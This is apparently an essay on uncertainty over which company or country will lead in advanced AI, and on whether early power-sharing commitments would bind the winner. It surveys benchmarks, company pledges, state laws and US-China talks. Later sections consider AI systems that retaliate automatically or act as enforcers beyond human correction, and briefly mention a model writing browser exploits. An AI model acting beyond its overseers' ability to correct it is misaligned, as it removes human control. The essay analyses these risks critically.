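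Even a company that is likely to lead can also be easier to persuade if it doubts that leading will be worth a fortune. Suppose a company with a 90% chance of leading is asked to promise 100 units if it leads and leading turns out to be worth a fortune. If it thinks the chance of such a fortune is 1%, it expects to give up only 0.9 units, and a small favour would be enough to secure the promise. If it thinks the chance is 50%, it expects to give up 45 units and would want much more in return.

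How much is unknown about who will hold advanced AI depends on whether we consider companies, states or individuals. Suppose, for illustration, that three American companies each have a 30% chance of leading and a Chinese company has 10%. No company can count on winning, but there is a 90% chance that the winner will be American. A nurse in Ohio or Chengdu has practically no chance of controlling the winning system, whichever company builds it. Under this forecast, the veil of uncertainty is much thicker for companies than for states, and most people have almost no uncertainty about whether they will be in control.

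### Companies

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into one score for each AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Including Claude 3 Opus, 17 models had taken the lead since then by June 2026. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead was 98 days.

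The count exaggerates how often the leading company changed, because companies often overtake their own models. According to Epoch's release dates and scores, OpenAI held first place for nearly all of the period from September 2024 to June 2026. Google held it twice, for about three weeks each time.

But OpenAI's margin was often tiny. In June 2026 its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, and says that some leads would have lasted moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

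The contest became more open in the autumn of 2026. In late October, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon. The public could not yet use it, but the blogger Zvi reported in *AI #192* that it topped an index from the company Artificial Analysis. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on a different index, run by Epoch. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Ten days later, OpenAI had a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that matched Fable 5.2, according to Zvi in *AI #195*.

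A high score does not show which model is best in practice. In *AI #197*, Zvi thought GPT-6.2 Astra was intelligent but had become less useful in many ways, and he kept mostly using an Anthropic model. Epoch now also estimates the probability that one model is better than another. Bogaart and colleagues give a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which leaves a 28% chance that Opus 5.5 is at least as capable despite its lower score. If it is that hard to tell who is ahead today, nobody can be confident about who will be ahead in three years.

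The ranking is clearer below the top three companies. When Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, it scored about 3 points less than the leading model, and xAI's Grok 4.3, released the same month, scored about 9 points less. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so these gaps were equal to roughly three months and eight months of progress. Both companies are very rich, but money alone had not been enough to put either in the lead.

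But a company without a lot of money has no chance. The amount of new AI computing power installed each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Bogaart and colleagues, so a company that buys the same amount next year as this year will see its share of new capacity fall by 60%. Zvi reported that Anthropic had arranged $63 billion of debt to pay for TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. A newcomer would need to raise money on that scale just to compete.

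Such spending keeps new competitors out but doesn't determine which of the existing ones will win. It also makes some rivals depend on each other. Anthropic relies partly on chips designed by Google, and Google gains from selling them even when Anthropic's models beat its own.

The veil among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore looks fairly thick. This conclusion deserves only moderate confidence, because the public scores cover released models and each company also knows about its own unreleased ones. A company with a much better unreleased model would already be less uncertain about its position, and its rivals might not find out for months. The veil is thinner for Meta and xAI, and smaller companies no longer have one.

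### The United States and China

Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 is American. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch found that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

More recent estimates mostly compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. This is a fair substitute for comparing the two countries, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had been four months behind closed models on average since January, or 8 points on the index. This method treats an open model as caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the gap is six months.

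In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it.

AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treated this result as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

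In 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months, so the Chinese models seemed to be catching up. But two American models had shown unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026, and AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would match them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records that in October the next version of GLM was six to seven months behind on Epoch's own index of hacking skills. The two organisations used different tests, so the figures do not show whether the gap had widened again.

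| Source and date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

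The true gap in general ability may be larger than the May estimate. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. American companies also do not always release their best models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also examined GLM-5.2 and judged that it probably had the best hacking skills of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

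The difference in computing power is much larger. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. According to research described by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, China is also more exposed than the United States to disruption of the chip supply. Stewart also mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, so official figures may miss some of what China has.

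China is only about half a year behind the United States, which is surprising given that it has a seventh of the computing power. This may be because following is easier than leading. A company can train its model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation, and it can learn from published research which approaches work. The gap might grow if American companies got better at preventing distillation or published less. It might shrink if China learned to make enough good chips of its own.

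No accepted formula converts these figures into odds, but a reasonable guess is that the United States has an 80% to 90% chance of leading. In Forethought's model, those odds still leave a large surplus, though the United States could insist on the larger share. The two countries therefore still face some uncertainty about which of them will lead, but not much. Confidence in this conclusion is moderate, because a few years of very fast or very slow progress could change the odds greatly.

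### Everyone else

No state other than the United States and China has a realistic prospect of leading in AI, and this is the firmest of the conclusions about states. All the others together have received about 18% of the computing power since 2022. In May 2025 the French company Mistral released a model that scored about 135 on Epoch's index, when the best Chinese model scored about 139 and the best American one about 147. Britain, France, Japan, India and the Gulf states may all build useful AI, but they would be unwise to plan on winning the race. They are no longer behind a veil of uncertainty about whether they will lead.

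Some of them still have something to bargain with. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a Dutch company makes the machines needed to print them. As suppliers, Taiwan and the Netherlands have influence over the contenders, but they could lose it if the contenders found other sources.

Open-weight models also give smaller states access to capabilities that the leaders had six months earlier, and these can be substantial. Researchers at Epoch gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but users had not yet received. The model built working attacks on six versions of the browser without human help, for about $1,000 each.

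The value of a lead depends on how long it lasts. If a rival can download a model with nearly the same abilities six months later, the leader has six months to use those abilities alone. Today that is enough time to repair software before attackers get equally good tools, but probably not enough to dominate a major power.

### People within one country

In the United States, only a handful of people have any chance of personally controlling the most advanced AI. They include the president, the heads of a few companies and perhaps some senior officials. Everyone else can be highly confident that they won't control it, so they are no longer behind a veil of uncertainty. They can expect to live under whatever rules those few people accept.

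Ordinary people can now buy some protection against being left poor. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, and a pension fund that holds shares in every competing AI company gains whichever one wins. But shares may give their owners little control, since a company can sell most of its shares and still reserve the main decisions for a small group. Nor would shares protect people from someone who used AI to take over the government, because that person could cancel them.

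It is unclear which of the few people with a chance would prevail. The head of an AI company controls the model and understands it best, but the president commands the army and can send officials into the data centres. This part of the veil is moderately thick, though confidence in that assessment is low because nothing comparable to Epoch's index measures the balance of power between a government and its companies.

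The two main political parties face a different kind of uncertainty, which depends on when advanced AI arrives. If it arrives before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, his administration will be in charge of the government's response. If it arrives later, either party might be. A party that expects it to arrive later is in the position the insurance theory describes. The veil between the parties is therefore thick for now (moderate confidence).

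### What could end the uncertainty

The most sudden change would come from AI systems that speed up AI research. They could make leads that look small today decisive, even if those leads got no longer. Suppose the first company to build such systems could do research ten times faster. With a seven-week lead, it would make 70 weeks of progress at the old pace, or about 19 points on Epoch's index, before the next company reached the same speed. With a seven-month lead, it would make nearly six years of progress.

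There are signs of movement in this direction. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. The figure is not an independent measurement, because Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led. Cunningham and colleagues cautioned in the same month that, although AI helps to improve AI, this help is not yet enough on its own to keep progress accelerating.

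Epoch's index is consistent with either reading. The top score rose from 161 in April 2026 to 174 on 9 November, a gain of 13 points in less than seven months, compared with the roughly 8 points expected from the earlier trend. Epoch has revised its method since April, but this changed strong models' scores by only about a point on average. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI's contributions to research could be speeding up progress, and add that Fable 5.2's score is just one data point.

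Forecasters disagree by decades. Zvi wrote in November 2026 that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year if trends continue. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. A panel of experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. The survey used a demanding definition, requiring AI to outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the panel disagrees with the faster forecasts less than the dates suggest.

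Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive adds to the uncertainty about who will lead. Suppose the United States has a 95% chance of leading if advanced AI arrives within three years, because China has no time to catch up, and a 65% chance if it takes decades. If both timelines are equally likely, its chance is 80%. Evidence that the three-year timeline is right would raise that to 95%, even if no American model improved relative to a Chinese one, and in Forethought's model the United States would then refuse an even split. News about timing can therefore damage a bargain as much as news about who is ahead.

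Companies may also deliberately reveal who is ahead. OpenAI has published how well its basic models predict text at each stage of their development, and Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI asked other companies to do the same, so that everyone can judge how fast the frontier is moving. This would help governments decide when to act. Each company would also learn its place in the race earlier than it does now, and Hirshleifer found that this kind of news could undermine insurance.

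Forethought expected an intelligence explosion to end the chance to agree on sharing power, but ordinary politics could end it sooner. A company that expects to win has more reason to spend money shaping the rules, and more money to spend. The other contenders, and the citizens who would want limits, might then find that the rules already favor the likely winner.

So far, money has gone to both sides of the debate over AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards on AI. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. These contributions fund political campaigning, which US law treats separately from lobbying. They do not show that either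 side expects to win the race to develop advanced AI. A company may also support a strict rule because it would burden a rival more.

The sums are still small for companies of this size. Anthropic's $20 million is about 0.03% of the debt it arranged for chips. If a leading company thought only one law was keeping it from a decisive strategic advantage, it could spend a hundred times as much on politics and hardly slow its purchases of computing power.

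## Whether early commitments would bind the eventual leader

A promise to share the gains from advanced AI requires little sacrifice while the odds are even, but a large one from the winner once one side has won. Beforehand, each side gives up only a chance of winning. In the two-power model, a country that has agreed to an even split and then becomes certain of winning gets 5,000 units if it keeps its word and 10,000 if it breaks it.

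Signing an agreement early achieves nothing if breaking it carries no extra penalty. In that case, a country will reject an even split once its chance of winning passes about 92.5%, whether or not it has signed, because it faces the same choice between 5,000 units and a gamble on the whole. An early deal therefore binds the leader only if breaking it is penalized more heavily than never signing. For a leader that is certain to win, the extra penalty has to exceed 5,000 units, or half the total.

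Capping how much each side can promise in early deals would make the deals more durable and limit the damage from bad ones. If each side has promised the other only 10% of what it wins, a winner that honours the deal keeps 9,000 units, and a side will break the deal only when it is about 99% sure of winning.

### When the threat of retaliation is enough

Two rivals can keep a bargain that no court can enforce if each expects to need the other's cooperation later. Suppose each side gets 5 units a year while both keep the agreement. A side that cheats gets 8 units in the first year, before the other finds out and retaliates, and 1 unit a year after that. Compared with keeping the agreement, it gains 3 units in the first year and loses 4 in every later year.

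Whether a side gains by cheating depends on how much it values the future. Let *d* be the value a side places today on a unit it will receive next year, so that a unit in two years is worth *d*², and so on. Keeping the agreement is worth 5/(1 − *d*), and cheating is worth 8 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both by 1 − *d* shows that keeping the agreement is at least as good when 5 ≥ 8 − 7*d*, or *d* ≥ 3/7 (about 0.43). A government would therefore cheat only if it were so short-sighted that it valued a unit next year at less than 3/7 of a unit today.

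If cheating brings a decisive strategic advantage, the rival can no longer retaliate, and the cheat gets 10 units a year forever. That is more than the 5 units a year it would get by keeping the agreement, so no degree of patience will sustain the agreement. Forethought draws the same conclusion about sanctions and a bad reputation, which deter a state only if it will need others later.

A real government would not be sure that cheating would work. Suppose a government that cheats gets 8 in the first year, then 10 a year if its bid for dominance succeeds or 1 a year if it fails.

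| Chance that cheating succeeds | Lowest *d* at which a side keeps the agreement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.49 |
| 20% | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.88 |
| 45% or more | None |

Slow detection has a similar effect. If cheating always fails in the end but nobody notices for four years, the cheating side collects 8 units in each of those years, and a side will keep the agreement only if its *d* is at least 0.81. Patience therefore helps a lot to sustain an agreement when cheating is likely to fail and be noticed quickly, but much less otherwise.

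### Growing at the same pace

Forethought suggests that the two powers could stay in a repeated game by growing in step. They would keep roughly the balance they had agreed on, and each would retaliate against small breaches before they became large ones. This works only if each can see what the other has and no single breach can be decisive. Cold War arms treaties relied on satellites and inspectors to show each side what the other had. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty addressed the second condition by limiting defences so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other. Rivals in AI might similarly leave each side able to disable the other's systems, but only by losing its own.

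Computing power is fairly easy to inspect. Scher and colleagues point out that training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Under their draft treaty, intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through supply records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. Later, engineers might develop tamper-resistant devices that show whether a chip is running an existing model or training a new one.

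Ideas are much harder to inspect than chips. One researcher can carry a better training method in memory, so the draft treaty relies on interviews and whistleblowers to discover it. Developers in other countries could also undermine a halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US and China stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

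Fast progress would make every inspection less useful. In its paper on the intelligence explosion, Forethought imagines the twentieth century at ten times its real speed, with the Cuban missile crisis over in 31 hours. If AI sped up research tenfold, a monthly inspection would have to cover what used to be ten months of progress. Forethought also concedes that a country might secretly build up the technologies it needed to break away.

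The threat of retaliation is also dangerous. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) warns that a country that falls behind has a strong reason to attack before its rival is out of reach. It adds that people disagree sharply over whether such an attack could disable the rival's AI without starting a full-scale war. If it could not, the threat that holds the agreement together might cause a catastrophe.

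### Dividing the promise into stages

Countries can also commit in stages, through the kind of twenty-year agreement Forethought suggests. The stronger side gives up less at each stage, so it has less to gain by cheating.

A fixed end date encourages a race to be stronger at the next negotiation, and it also gives each side a reason to cheat. In the last year, a side that cheats takes 8 units and has no later years in which to lose 4, so both sides do better by cheating. If both sides foresee this, they have nothing to lose by cheating in the year before, and so on back to the start.

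Two countries could avoid a known final year by renewing their agreement early. If they add a year to a ten-year agreement every January, it always has at least nine years left, and a refusal to extend gives the other side nine years' warning. This helps only while the two remain roughly equal, because a country that gains a decisive strategic advantage will not wait for the next renewal date to back out.

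### Letting AI carry out the treaty

Advanced AI might allow governments to make promises that nobody can make credibly today. Forethought imagines a country giving an AI system control of some of its weapons, so that the system will retaliate against a breach even if retaliation no longer does the country any good. A human government might hesitate to retaliate in that situation, and its rival might count on that. The Soviet Union had a crude forerunner, Dead Hand, meant to ensure a nuclear counterattack after its leaders were dead. Forethought thinks AI could fit the response to the size of the breach.

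A country could also give an AI system the power to damage the country itself if its leaders broke the deal. This is the most direct way to increase the penalty for cheating, but in the two-power model the damage would have to destroy more than half of the prize.

The rival has to believe that the system would act. Forethought admits that this may be difficult to verify, and the evidence from current AI is discouraging. Scher and colleagues note that nobody can adjust a model's internal parameters by hand to give it a particular goal, or say with certainty how it would behave in situations unlike its training. Until that changes, an inspector could give the system the full text of the treaty and still not know whether it would obey.

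The US and China could instead build a single enforcer together. Forethought describes an impartial army, strong enough to deter either country and controlled by AI systems that both helped design. In the past, anyone who captured such a force would have ruled the world. Forethought hopes that joint design could make the AI tamper-proof and easy to check.

An AI enforcer has the same weakness in a more serious form. The owners of an ordinary AI system can switch it off if it misreads a treaty, but an enforcer cannot restrain countries that can switch it off. If two countries got the enforcer's goals slightly wrong, they would have created a power stronger than either of them and would have no way to correct it. Buchanan asked who would restrain the enforcer in his island example, and using an AI does not answer that question any better.

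A less alarming proposal is for the two powers to merge some functions, as European states gradually did with trade policy, competition rules and, for many, currency. Each would then depend on the other. This resembles Hardin's explanation of why constitutions last. It also has the same limit, because AI might let one country replace whatever it used to get from its partner.

Forethought is unsure whether any high-stakes deal of this kind is possible, but is more hopeful than not, partly because countries could combine several of these methods. This would help less against a sudden breakthrough than against ordinary cheating, because inspection, retaliation and mutual dependence would all fail together if one side no longer needed to fear the other.

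### Building AI together

Goldstein and Salib try to eliminate the lead instead of restraining the leader. They think disarmament is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. A country that builds fewer missiles has more money for schools and hospitals, but one that gives up advanced AI also gives up new medicines and economic growth. Unlike a missile, however, a model is code that can be copied at almost no cost, so both sides can have it. If the leader always gave its rival a copy, neither would gain a military advantage from having the best model.

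A bare promise to share would not be credible, because a country could develop a better model in secret and hand over an inferior one. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose that the US and China merge two of their best laboratories, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one that stays ahead of all others. Both governments would put their AI investment into it. The laboratory would train one basic model and adapt it separately for each country. The two countries would also split the computing power for running models roughly equally, since a country with 10,000 times fewer running copies would gain little from owning the same model.

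The plan has one advantage over a treaty. Researchers from the two countries would work side by side, so an advance by either group would soon reach the other without anyone having to decide to share it. But each government could still keep a secret laboratory that used all the joint laboratory's results and added its own. The joint laboratory would not make such a project easier to detect, though as long as it remained the best in the world, it would make the project harder to staff and less tempting.

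The United States would also have to give up more than two-fifths of its AI computing power if the two countries pooled everything they have received since 2022 and divided it equally. The plan therefore depends on the favourable conditions it is meant to create. A country that expects to win will not merge its best laboratory with its rival's, and the two countries are less evenly matched in chips than in models.

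### What AI companies promised

A company is easier to bind than a superpower because it is subject to courts and a government. AI companies have made several promises about what they would do if they, or a rival, came close to winning.

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety. It said that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI was then a small nonprofit, so it could not know whether it would give or receive this help.

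Nobody can say that OpenAI has broken this promise, because it has never announced that a rival meets the conditions. OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is, and no outsider has an obvious right to sue. Two companies that were equally close could each wait for the other to give way. Rivals have since topped public rankings and OpenAI has kept competing, as one would expect whether or not it still took the pledge seriously.

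OpenAI's cap on profits had more definite terms. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could raise money from investors. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above the caps to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In May 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did in a world with many good AGI companies. OpenAI had also said that investors who could provide the amount of money it needed wanted ordinary shares. It completed the change to ordinary shares in October 2025. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

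Suppose, with invented figures, that everyone's capped claims came to $1 trillion. If the company eventually paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the cap. Under the new arrangement, it would receive $2.6 trillion from its 26% stake, plus whatever the further shares brought. If the company paid out only $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap and would now receive $260 billion. The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does fairly well, and much worse if it succeeds on the scale the cap was designed for.

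Altman's explanation also raises a doubt, because if no company was going to dominate, the cap would hardly ever have applied and keeping it would have cost investors little. Some investors may have disliked its complexity, but others presumably thought OpenAI had a real chance of exceeding it.

Another of OpenAI's commitments, nonprofit control of the business, survived the same restructuring. In December 2024 OpenAI planned to end that control, but it dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and could have gone to court. The nonprofit still appoints the company's board, though most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on that board, which makes its control less independent.

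Anthropic made the clearest promise to stop when its September 2023 policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities. It dropped that pledge in February 2026 and now expects to hold back only if it has a significant lead. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, those developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

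That argument is serious and may well be right. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge in 2023, so it could have foreseen the problem. Keeping the pledge later meant giving up more. The new condition is sensible in one respect, since a company with a large lead has less to lose by stopping. However, recent leads have mostly been short, so the condition may seldom apply, and Anthropic judges for itself whether it does.

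### The White House accord

In September 2026, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed an accord on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its terms as voluntary commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

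Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the four layers of control. Each company monitors its own models, including for attempts to break into computer systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and an independent board committee receives both sets of findings and makes sure the problems are fixed. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and discuss the standards with its rivals.

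The administration met the companies again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees meet by then. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has missed a deadline, but a company that misses one will pay no fine.

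The leading companies were behind a fairly thick veil when they signed and agreed on terms that treat all signatories alike, as Buchanan would expect. But the accord does not require anyone to share gains, stop or give up control, so it would not prevent a leader from turning its lead into power. Raustiala's observation that uncertain states tend to sign treaties that change little seems to apply to companies too.

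### The state laws

Several American states have gone further and passed laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to resemble it, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both place their main duties on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, which New York requires them to do within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also targets developers of the most advanced models.

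These laws are general in form, because they name no company and will apply to any newcomer that grows large enough. But anyone could have listed the half-dozen or so companies that the thresholds would cover. The laws are less objectionable than Vermeule's hypothetical statute against thieves named Vermeule, because they punish only future conduct and treat the covered companies alike. Still, the legislators who vote for them and the companies that lobby over them know whom they will burden.

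Delaying a law that applies to large companies adds little uncertainty about which ones it will bind. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, about a year before it takes effect. That gave companies time to prepare, but OpenAI and Google had no reason to doubt that they would still be large. It is harder to predict a year ahead which company will have the best model. A law could use that uncertainty by putting extra duties only on the company with the best model when the law takes effect. Each company would then weigh the burden of bearing those duties against the protection of having them imposed on a rival. A company might also hold back its best model to avoid the duties, so the law would have to count unreleased models as well.

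California's law partly addresses the problem of voluntary pledges, because a large developer that fails to follow its own published plan can face a civil penalty. But the company can revise the plan as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law therefore discourages companies from breaking their commitments secretly, but not from abandoning them openly, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

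The penalties are also small for companies of this size. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger sum is about 0.005% of the debt Anthropic arranged to pay for chips. A fine may embarrass a company, but it would not deter one that thought a breach would win the race. State laws also face a political threat. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

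### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In late September 2026 the United States and China, the two governments that matter most, announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that China's uses "AI" and the American one uses "SI". Neither text limits what either country may build.

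On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences. Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers. Two Chinese ministries objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

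Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said on television the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own.

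VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. Global Times quotes Xi only as wanting AI to remain under human control. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Compliance would be harder to verify than a limit on missile launchers, which inspectors can count, because an inspector could hardly tell whether a general had thought about a machine's recommendation before approving it.

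The rule that major military action requires a human decision is easy to keep for now, because no president wants to hand a war over to a machine. It would be harder to keep if commanders found that they lost battles by waiting for a human. It would also rule out one of Forethought's remedies, an AI system that retaliates by itself against a breach.

None of this divides future power between the two countries. Bessent said that the understanding on human control had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The dialogue leaves the leader free to do everything that early agreement is supposed to prevent, but it may still be useful as a first step, because governments that have never exchanged testing methods are unlikely to let inspectors into each other's data centres.

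### What it cost to break a promise

Anthropic could drop its pause commitment by publishing a new policy, risking only its reputation. OpenAI needed more consent to remove its profit cap, but the investors who had to agree stood to gain from removing it. When OpenAI tried to end its nonprofit's control, two public officials with legal powers could object, and it backed down. The commitment with the most serious consequences for breaking it therefore held best. This is weak evidence, because it rests on very few cases and keeping the nonprofit in charge may have cost OpenAI's investors less than keeping the cap would have.

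OpenAI's replacement for its cap also points to a stronger kind of commitment. Under the cap, the nonprofit had to wait for a future surplus that the company might prefer to keep. The nonprofit now owns shares, so anyone who wanted its portion would have to take property it already has. Forethought observes that escrow, in which a neutral party holds assets until the terms of a deal are met, cannot hold wealth that does not exist yet. Shares partly solve this for companies, since they exist today and rise in value with whatever the company later earns. A developer could give shares to an independent trust now, instead of promising part of a future windfall as the Windfall Clause proposes.

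States have no equivalent asset to give each other, except perhaps chips and data centres. If the US placed a large stock of chips in a neutral country under joint control, it would have to seize them to break its promise to share them, and everyone would see it do so. The chips would lose value as better ones appeared, so the US would have to keep adding to the stock for as long as the promise was meant to last.

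Ownership protects the weaker party only while someone enforces it. A court can stop a rich company from cancelling a trust's shares, but it can't stop a company or government that is able to ignore the court. Transferring assets early therefore works well if the leader only becomes rich, even by trillions of dollars, but gives no protection if the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage.
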